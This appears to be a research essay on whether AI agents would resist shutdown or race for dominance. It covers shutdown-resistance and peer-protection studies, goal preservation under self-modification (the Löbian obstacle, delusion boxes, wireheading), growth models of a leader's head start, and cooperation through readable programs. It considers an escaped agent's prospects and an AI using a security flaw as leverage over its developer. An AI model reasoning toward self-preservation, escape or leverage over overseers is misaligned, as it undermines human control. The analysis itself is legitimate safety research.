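An agent may resist shutdown because it has reasoned that shutdown would stop it reaching its goal, or because it has learned from human writing how someone under threat behaves. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) favours the first explanation, arguing that the behaviour comes from pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of the situation. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a human-like self-preservation trait, and suggests that a pattern of internal model activity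 associated with the trait could help detect and reduce the behaviour.

Imitation explains the protection of peers more easily than pursuit of the assigned task does, since saving another model did nothing for that task. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be reproducing a human instinct, learned from their training data, to protect loved ones or even strangers. But the agents at Hugging Face acted with a clear purpose, and few stories could have taught them to worry about a benchmark's scorer. Both explanations could be true of the same model.

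An experiment could separate them by independently varying how shutdown affects the agent's goal and how closely the threat resembles a human death. For example, an experimenter could tell a chess agent that a successor with the same goal would use the agent's computer to play twice as many games. The experimenter could describe this replacement as the end of a numbered process, or tell the agent that it is about to die.

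| Situation | An agent reasoning from its goal | An agent imitating people |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown means less chess, in neutral words | Resists | Complies |
| Shutdown means less chess, described as death | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown means more chess, in neutral words | Accepts | Complies |
| Shutdown means more chess, described as death | Accepts | Resists |

The top and bottom rows distinguish the two agents. Anthropic's test in which the replacement had identical priorities came close to the bottom row, but the models knew about the successor only from an email, so their doubts about it could have been reasonable. A better test would let the agent examine the successor's record.

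The goal should also come from training. *ShutdownMod* notes that tests with a goal in the prompt cannot show how a model would act on a misaligned goal it acquired in training, and recommends testing models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers could also look for contradictions, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does. They could ask the same model whether to approve an upgrade, once as the old system and once as the new one, with identical evidence about which plays better chess. A model that cared only about chess would give the same answer both times, so if it favoured whichever system it was assigned to be, concern for chess could not explain its choice.

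## Whether an agent can keep its goals as it improves

A chess program that cares only about chess should accept being replaced by a stronger program that also cares about chess. Gans and Salib both doubt that an agent could be sure its replacement would share its goal. Researchers have studied whether an agent could get that assurance from a mathematical proof, from its own reasons for keeping the goal, or from tests.

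### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the program reasons from a fixed set of axioms and acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because that would require doing all the successor's thinking in advance. It needs the general principle that any action that can be proved safe from the axioms is in fact safe.

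The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that rules this principle out. If a set of axioms proves "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", then the axioms prove P. Let P be "deleting every chess program is safe". A program that can prove its own axioms trustworthy can prove that if they prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. It could prove any other action safe in the same way.

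The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if the axioms prove S, then deletion is safe". Suppose the axioms prove S. They then also prove that they prove S, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results, the axioms prove that deletion is safe, so by the general principle deletion is safe. This argument shows that if the axioms prove S, then deletion is safe. That is S itself, so the argument has proved S, and it follows that deletion is safe.

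Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. It arises even if the successor is no cleverer than its maker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't affirm that its reasoning is sound even before it changes anything.

An agent can still trust a weaker reasoner. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a method that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed. It starts with the standard axioms of mathematics, adds an axiom stating that they are sound, then another stating that the enlarged set is sound, and so on up to seven. An agent with all seven extra axioms can approve a successor with six, which can approve one with five. Each successor may be faster than the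 one before, but it can prove less, and after seven rewrites the agent has to stop.

### A button that nobody presses

Simply letting the agent trust its own axioms causes a worse problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It concludes that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent limited to the standard axioms presses the button because it cannot justify waiting, for the same reason that it cannot justify good rewrites.

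Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more promising result, an endless series of axiom sets in which each set proves the next one sound for a limited kind of claim. A computer must be able to check these claims up to any given moment, such as the claim that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. An agent that discounts the future can use this series to justify any number of rewrites. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that such results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

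An agent could also rely on probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch theorems in which an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one calculation. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later self to work out anything new.

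An agent that decides one situation at a time may fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, someone offers an agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is less than one-third likely to choose green, it should choose red. The theorem for such agents assumes that cases like this don't arise, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. Using probabilities may not remove the other paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, led to the same endless postponement.

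None of this would stop an agent in serious danger from improving itself. In the earlier comparison between improving and refusing, the agent needed to know the chance *r* that its successor would keep its goals. The Löbian obstacle means an agent generally can't use proof to raise *r* to exactly 1, but an agent facing shutdown might accept 0.9. The theorem doesn't help the agent tell whether *r* is 0.5 or 0.999. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) works within this limit and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

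### Whether an agent would want to keep its goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument that agents would protect their goals, and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

One example is an agent that plays chess by sending text commands and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends partly on whether it scores the future with its present utility function or its future one, and on whether it foresees that it would play differently after the change.

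Suppose the agent has 1,000 games left and expects to win 600 of them. After the change, it would have no reason to try, so it would win only 100.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 600 | 1,000 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, expecting to play as before | 600 | 600 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, expecting to play badly | 600 | 100 |

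The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, so it might change it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved that an agent would leave its utility function alone if it modified itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and proved that an optimal realistic agent may modify itself, but only in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original standards.

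This supports the fourth assumption of the argument for racing, but only with regard to the agent's motive. It does not show that the agent would succeed in keeping its goal, because an agent in the model knows exactly what each modification will do, while an agent about to retrain a network with billions of adjustable numbers does not. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that a self-improving system needs an explicit internal model of how it handles inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications. Without such an internal model, an agent could lose its goal even if it had good reason to keep it.

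The realistic agent is also the hardest to correct, because it will protect a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. If its designers intended its goal to develop as it learned more about human values, the agent will prefer to become one that has stopped learning.

### Cheating without changing the goal

The theorem about realistic agents leaves another loophole. The chess agent could keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program to report a win after every game. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. By their formula, if the agent would otherwise average a reward of 0.6 per step, it starts using the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the box exists. Of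 the four kinds of agent they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it can lose only the code that keeps the box running. In a simplified case, the code either stays the same or becomes that of a "simpleton" that gives itself no reward. Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to survive. They suggest that an agent with some other goal might also seek safety before using the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

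A successor that lost its maker's goals might therefore remain active. It might be more dangerous than one that still had the goal of playing chess, because it would have no use for its resources except survival.

An agent might also give up its abilities voluntarily. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a choice called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version in which an agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except a default action. A utility maximizer accepts the offer if it is genuine. If it mistakenly accepts a false one, it ends up with very little and can't recover.

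### Testing a successor

An agent that can't prove its successor safe can test several candidates and adopt one that passes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a candidate can be any program, no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Adding randomness to the test doesn't help, since no randomized test can be right with a probability of at least two-thirds on every candidate.

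Safe improvement could still be possible despite this result. A test that rejects every successor never approves a bad one, and a cautious test might approve enough good ones to be useful. An agent that writes its own candidates also has no reason to write one that contradicts the test. The result matters more for a trained successor that has worked out how its maker tests it, because it could adapt its behaviour to the test.

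Moser and colleagues show that a reliable test does exist if there are finitely many candidates and each runs for a limited time, but the guarantee covers only behavior within that limit. They construct a chain of updates in which the score on the limited test rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, an agent might test each successor on 100 games of chess, and each successor might win one more of those games than the last but two fewer of the thousands that follow. After 30 updates, the latest successor would win 30 more test games than the original and 60 fewer of the later ones.

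In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a related weakness in tests of real coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method is to build on the versions that score best on programming tasks, but they found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. The mismatch concerns ability, but an agent that wants its goals to last has a similar problem, because it needs to know how its successor's successors will turn out.

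### Goals and traits in trained models

Training can push real models towards something like the delusion box, even though they do not rewrite a utility function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to summarize text. When the model's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Both were about 0.20 when an outside evaluation set the reward. In a third version, the model graded itself but the grades did not affect its reward. It was still overconfident, but its grades did not climb in the same way.

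The model may not have planned any of this, since training reinforces whatever raises the reward. The result is still evidence of a risk for an agent that plans to let its successor grade its own work. It is weaker evidence about an agent that would grade its successor's work itself, and the comparison with the outside evaluation suggests that such an agent would do better.

An agent might also pass on its traits unintentionally. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then train a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too,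 and has even opened an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Another group found it in a small Gemma model.

An agent that couldn't describe its own goals might still pass them on to its successor this way. But the transfer happens only sometimes, and a liking for cats that comes from a prompt is a much shallower trait than a final goal. The agent could also pass on its faults, or give its successor a rival's traits by training it on the rival's outputs, and it couldn't prevent either just by reading the data.

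The effect may also depend on how the student learns. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. If that is right, the experiments are a poor guide to what a successor trained from scratch would inherit.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* also found that further training can change how a model misbehaves while its total misbehaviour stays about the same. An agent that checked only the total could miss the change.

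### Small losses over many generations

Small losses add up faster when each step is less reliable. If each successor keeps its maker's goals with probability *r*, and failures are independent, the chance that the original goals survive *n* generations is *r*^*n*.

| Chance of keeping goals in each generation | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent | 8 per cent |
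| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 98 per cent | 95 per cent |

An agent may therefore accept one successor but have reason to refuse a long series. Suppose that, counting only safety, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving as it is and a 95 per cent chance if it improves. With *r* at 99 per cent, one successor is worth 0.94, so it should improve. If it expects 50 generations, the series is worth only 0.57. But each successor that looks only one step ahead will find the next step worthwhile, so the series could continue well past the point where the first agent would have stopped it.

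The assumption that failures are independent across generations is a strong one. If every generation uses the same method, and that method has a 99 per cent chance of always working and a 1 per cent chance of failing immediately, the goals have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations. The chance of failure may also change as the agents become more capable. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves each time, because each successor is better at alignment than its maker, the goals have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving however long the series continues. If it starts at 1 per cent and doubles each time, because more capable successors are harder to align, the goals have a 49 per cent chance of surviving six generations.

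Later generations will not usually correct an early mistake, since each tries to pass on the goals it has. To catch one, someone has to compare the successor's goals with a record of the original ones before the successor is powerful enough to prevent the comparison. If this check caught nine out of ten failures, it would reduce a failure rate of 1 per cent per generation to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of keeping the goals for 50 generations would rise from 61 to 95 per cent.

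### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how the failure rate changes with capability. They could train a model to pursue an unusual goal, such as bending metal, and ask it to prepare the training data for a more capable model. They would then put the new model in unfamiliar situations and see whether it gave up rewards to bend metal. They would repeat this over many generations. If retention improved with capability, an agent would have less reason to fear its successors. If retention got worse, the result would support Salib's argument.

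The same experiment could test motive by letting the first model choose between a training method that produced a more capable successor and one that better preserved the goal. A model that consistently chose to preserve the goal would resemble Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, while one that always chose the more capable successor would show little of the caution that Salib expects.

Confirming a very low failure rate would take many trials. If 300 successors in a row kept the goal, a researcher could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 successes in a row. An agent that wanted the same assurance would need thousands of trials on successors about as capable as the one it planned to adopt.

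## How much a head start is worth

An agent that tests thousands of successors before adopting one gives its rivals time to improve. How risky this delay is depends on how much a head start is worth. If a small early lead grows until nobody can challenge it, the agent is safest growing first and takes a serious risk by waiting, as stated in the third and fifth assumptions. If the lead shrinks, or a weaker rival can still defend itself, the agent gains less by hurrying.

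### The intelligence explosion

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design an even better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

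*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if every AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to a superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI. The process could still be slow. If each generation took twice as long to build as the one before, the tenth would take 512 times as long as the first.

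Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the faster AI capabilities rise, the more likely it is that one project will gain a decisive lead. Rival projects are often months or years apart, so an AI that went from human level to far above it in a few days would probably finish before its nearest rival began. If the rise took several decades, many projects could make it together. He also thought an AI would be more likely than a government to use such a lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom suggested that risk aversion and internal disagreements restrain human organizations, and that an AI might have neither. The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so even a four-year lead in a very powerful technology may not last unless the leader is willing to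 stop rivals from catching up.

### A simple growth model

Suppose that a single number, *C*, measures an agent's capability, and that the agent's rate of improvement is proportional to *C* raised to a power *a*:

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^*a*

The constant *k* sets the overall speed of growth. Dividing the growth rate by *C* gives the agent's percentage growth rate, *k* × *C*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is above 1, this percentage rate rises with capability, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. If *a* is exactly 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays fixed. If *a* is below 1, the follower has the higher percentage rate and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

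In the table, the leader starts 1.8 times as capable as the follower. The follower's initial percentage growth rate would double its capability every 3.6 months if the rate stayed constant.

| Value of *a* | Ratio at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The follower stays about three months behind in every row, but the leader gains more in three months when *a* is higher. In the bottom row, the formula gives the leader infinite capability after 23 months, so the leader's growth would have to slow before then.

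In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If capability doubled at that pace and *a* were 1, a three-month lead would give a constant ratio of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. The eight-hour gap that Turchin and Denkenberger estimated between the first two AIs would give a lead of only 0.2 per cent.

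Whether a ratio of 1.8 makes the leader safe depends on how much stronger an attacker must be than the defender to succeed. An attacker that needed three times the defender's capability would need a lead of 5.7 months, and one that needed ten times would need a lead of about a year. Short delays matter little in this case. If an agent starts level with its rival and spends a week testing a successor, the rival gains an advantage of about 4.5 per cent, which never grows. If *a* were 1.2, the advantage would grow to about 9 per cent after a year.

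Real rivals may also improve at different rates. With *a* at 1, a follower that started three months late but doubled every three months would need 15 months to catch a leader that doubled every 3.6 months. The follower could also copy the leader's methods. If copying closed a tenth of the remaining gap each month, measured in doublings, a ratio of 1.8 would fall to about 1.2 in a year. But a leader that used its early advantage to buy more computers could raise its *k* and pull away even if *a* were 1.

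### Whether returns diminish

Two effects push *a* in opposite directions. A more capable agent gets more research done, but it has fewer easy improvements left to make. Suppose that doubling an agent's capability quadruples its useful research, but each further unit of capability then requires 1.5 times as much research. The rate of improvement rises by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. Since the rate more than doubles, *a* is above 1, at about 1.4. If each unit required three times as much research instead, the rate would rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and *a* would be about 0.4.

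Yampolskiy thinks ordinary self-improving software soon reaches diminishing returns. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and not at all after a few more rounds. A recursively self-improving system is supposed to avoid this because it also gets better at improving itself, but it would still face physical limits on computation, and some problems, such as playing checkers, already have perfect solutions. Yampolskiy adds that harmless-looking bugs could accumulate over generations, and that a system could become too complicated to understand itself.

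He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that the information in the *n*th version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Anyone could recreate the *n*th version from the first version and the number *n*, so it can't contain much more information than those two. This limit applies to a program that improves itself in isolation, but not to an agent that runs experiments or reads new data. Even an isolated program can become much faster without containing more information.

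Yampolskiy's own attempt to prove intentional self-improvement impossible is less convincing. He argues that if a program could turn itself into one that solves a certain problem, then it could already solve that problem, so it has not improved. The same reasoning would imply that a student who is able to learn to solve a problem gains nothing by learning it.

He accepts that AI is probably very far from any physical limit, so an AI could face diminishing returns and still end up far more capable than people. If there is a highest possible level of intelligence, he expects different AIs to converge on much the same design. A follower would then eventually catch up if the leader let it. A leader that expected this would have a reason to act while it was still ahead, much as a declining state may attack before its rival overtakes it.

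### The pace of progress in 2026

The most relevant evidence about *a* comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

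Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding new methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that AI may now be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. For the same reason, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

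A doubled pace therefore doesn't settle whether *a* is above 1. A one-off improvement in how researchers use AI would raise *k* rather than *a*, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the three stages of the loop separately: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now rates the first stage much stronger than before and the other two somewhat stronger. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would hold back progress from the start, but a shortage could still do so later. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

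Some new methods work well only in very large training runs, so an AI that could not get more computing power would benefit less from inventing them. This is a reason to lower the estimate of *a*. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is real but probably small. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident of an explosion. They all forecast that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose it over the world's best human team working without AI.

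Faster progress makes a head start more valuable even if *a* is 1. METR (2026) reported in January that its original measurements had shown task lengths doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a three-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.35, compared with 1.8 at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its set of tasks.

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

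The sharp fall may have little to do with AI improving AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then have solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research within a few months. If so, the fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up, which is evidence against the idea that an early lead in AI is permanent.

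Loss is also a poor guide to who is ahead. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of o3's later training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the trend in OpenAI's loss broke but two capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

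An agent deciding whether to race would need this kind of information about its rivals, but companies usually keep it secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's. But companies also have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, as Mowshowitz notes, so an agent that compared only public models could easily misjudge its position.

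### Time horizons and power

METR's doubling time refers to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model whose horizon is 1.8 times as long as a rival's is not necessarily 1.8 times as powerful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so a small gain on a test could be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse.

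The growth model has a serious problem because its result depends on the unit we use to measure progress. Suppose we replace the time horizon with an index that rises by one point each time the horizon doubles. The same progress is now a straight line, with *a* at 0, and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks, even though the agents themselves haven't changed. To say whether a lead grows, we need a unit that matches what decides a conflict between the agents, and nobody has such a unit.

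Even on METR's measure, increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

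The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error in human times would move the leader's and follower's horizons together, so it matters less for a lead of 1.8 than its size suggests. A larger weakness is that, in January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

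The tasks also test only some of the skills an agent would need in a conflict. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do worse when the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent planning to outmanoeuvre a government or a rival AI could check few of its answers in advance.

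A longer horizon can also add little to an agent's power when the agent has many chances to succeed. Suppose a leader has a 60 per cent chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt and a follower has a 40 per cent chance. After five independent attempts, their chances of having broken in are 99 and 92 per cent. The difference matters much more if they get only one attempt.

### Attack and defence

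A large lead makes an agent safe only if it can use that lead to stop attacks. In Jervis's account, a race is most likely when attack is easier than defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides spend more. Their models of ground invasions and some cyberattacks suggest that extra spending helps the attacker at first, then the defender as spending keeps rising.

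Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because an attacker can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. Germany invaded France in 1940 partly by avoiding the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both sides had spent twice as much, the defence might have done notably better.

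Software flaws can produce the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find any given one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds any that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent |
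| 50 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 per cent |

Better AI helps the attacker in the first half of the table and the defender in the second. A lead is also worth less when both sides find most of the flaws. When the defender finds 1 per cent of the flaws, going from 1 to 2 per cent raises the attacker's chance of getting in from 63 to 86 per cent. When the defender finds 99 per cent, going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the attacker's chance only from 60 to 63 per cent.

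The example assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds, but repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. If the defender found 99.9 per cent of the flaws but repaired only 95 per cent of those, an attacker that also found 99.9 per cent would still have more than a 99 per cent chance of getting in. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, attackers could therefore keep the advantage for a long time.

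An agent that can repair its own software can become safer without overpowering anyone, which weakens the third assumption. But it also depends on software, chips and power stations that belong to other people, and it may be unable to repair those. Other kinds of attack may not follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might follow it, but missile defence probably would not.

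### A company's lead and an agent's lead

Most of the evidence about leads in AI concerns companies, and an agent acting for itself is in a very different position. A company that is three months ahead can stay ahead by building new models, but each model stays roughly as it was when its training ended. If a model cannot improve itself, a rival company's model will match it after three months, and its own company's next model may surpass it sooner.

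An agent that escaped could try to improve itself, but would lose access to most of the company's resources. Suppose it had a tenth of the company's computing power to run both its research labour and its experiments. If the two matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, its research would go a tenth as fast. With *a* at 1 and progress depending only on research, its capability would double every 36 months instead of every 3.6. A rival that kept doubling every 3.6 months would erase a three-month lead in about 3.3 months.

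Yampolskiy reports a similar argument by J. Storrs Hall, who thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it could not compete with a specialist such as Intel. An AI that buys its upgrades has a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, at least while it depends on them.

The fifth assumption is therefore true of such an agent in one sense, since its advantage will soon disappear if it does nothing. But leaving to improve itself would not preserve the advantage for long either. The agent would do better if the company's future models shared its goals, because the company's computers and researchers would support them. An agent in the leading company may have more reason to influence its successors' training than to start a race of its own.

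## Whether agents could trust each other's promises

Even an agent that would gain little from a short lead may have to race if it can't tell whether its rivals will hold back. If its rivals could make promises it had reason to believe, it would have an easier way to protect itself than gaining power, and the sixth assumption would fail. People rely on courts and reputation to make promises believable, but neither can do much to an agent that has already won.

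Software agents may have better methods. An agent can show others the code that will make its decisions. It can also permanently delete a secret it has learned. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that people cannot reliably forget at will. Suppose an AI wants to use a flaw it has found in its developer's security as leverage in a negotiation. It could show the flaw to an inspecting program that confirms the flaw is real and then erases itself. The developer would learn of the AI's strength without learning how to fix the flaw. That would remove one of Fearon's obstacles to a settlement, as long as both sides trusted the inspecting program.

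### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs to act for them. Because a program is also a file that other programs can read, each program can examine the other before choosing. In a single round of the Hold and Grow game where growing alone is worth 5, both agents would ordinarily grow and get 2. But each agent could instead submit a program that holds if the other program is identical to it and grows otherwise.

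Two copies of the program both hold, and each agent gets 4. If one agent submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other agent's program grows and the first agent gets at most 2. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. This works without a court or a second round. He also proved that similar programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to hurt it.

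The weakness is that the programs must match exactly, so two that differ by one space will grow against each other instead of cooperating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

A program could instead simulate its rival to see what it would do. But the rival may be simulating it in turn, and the simulations would never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that holds without simulating with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the rival does against it. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 20 steps on average. Against a rival that always grows, the program would hold 5 per cent of the time, and the rival would average 2.15, far less than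 4. Larger groups are harder to handle because, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program that simulates two other players starts nearly two new simulations for each one it runs, so the simulations multiply.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program they call FairBot, which holds if it can prove, from standard axioms of arithmetic, that its rival will hold against it. Otherwise it grows. When two FairBots meet, both hold, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

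1. If the axioms prove that B holds, A will find the proof and hold. If they prove that A holds, B will hold.
2. A proof that both hold includes a proof about each. So if the axioms prove that both hold, both will in fact hold.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the axioms can prove step 2 as well.
4. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove step 2 also prove that both programs hold.
5. A and B each find this proof, and hold.

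The theorem that keeps an agent from proving its successor safe also helps two agents trust each other. The agents' programs do not have to match, and they can even use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot holds only if it has proved that the other program will hold. Sound axioms never prove a false statement, so if the other program is going to grow, FairBot grows too, and the other program gets 2 instead of 5.

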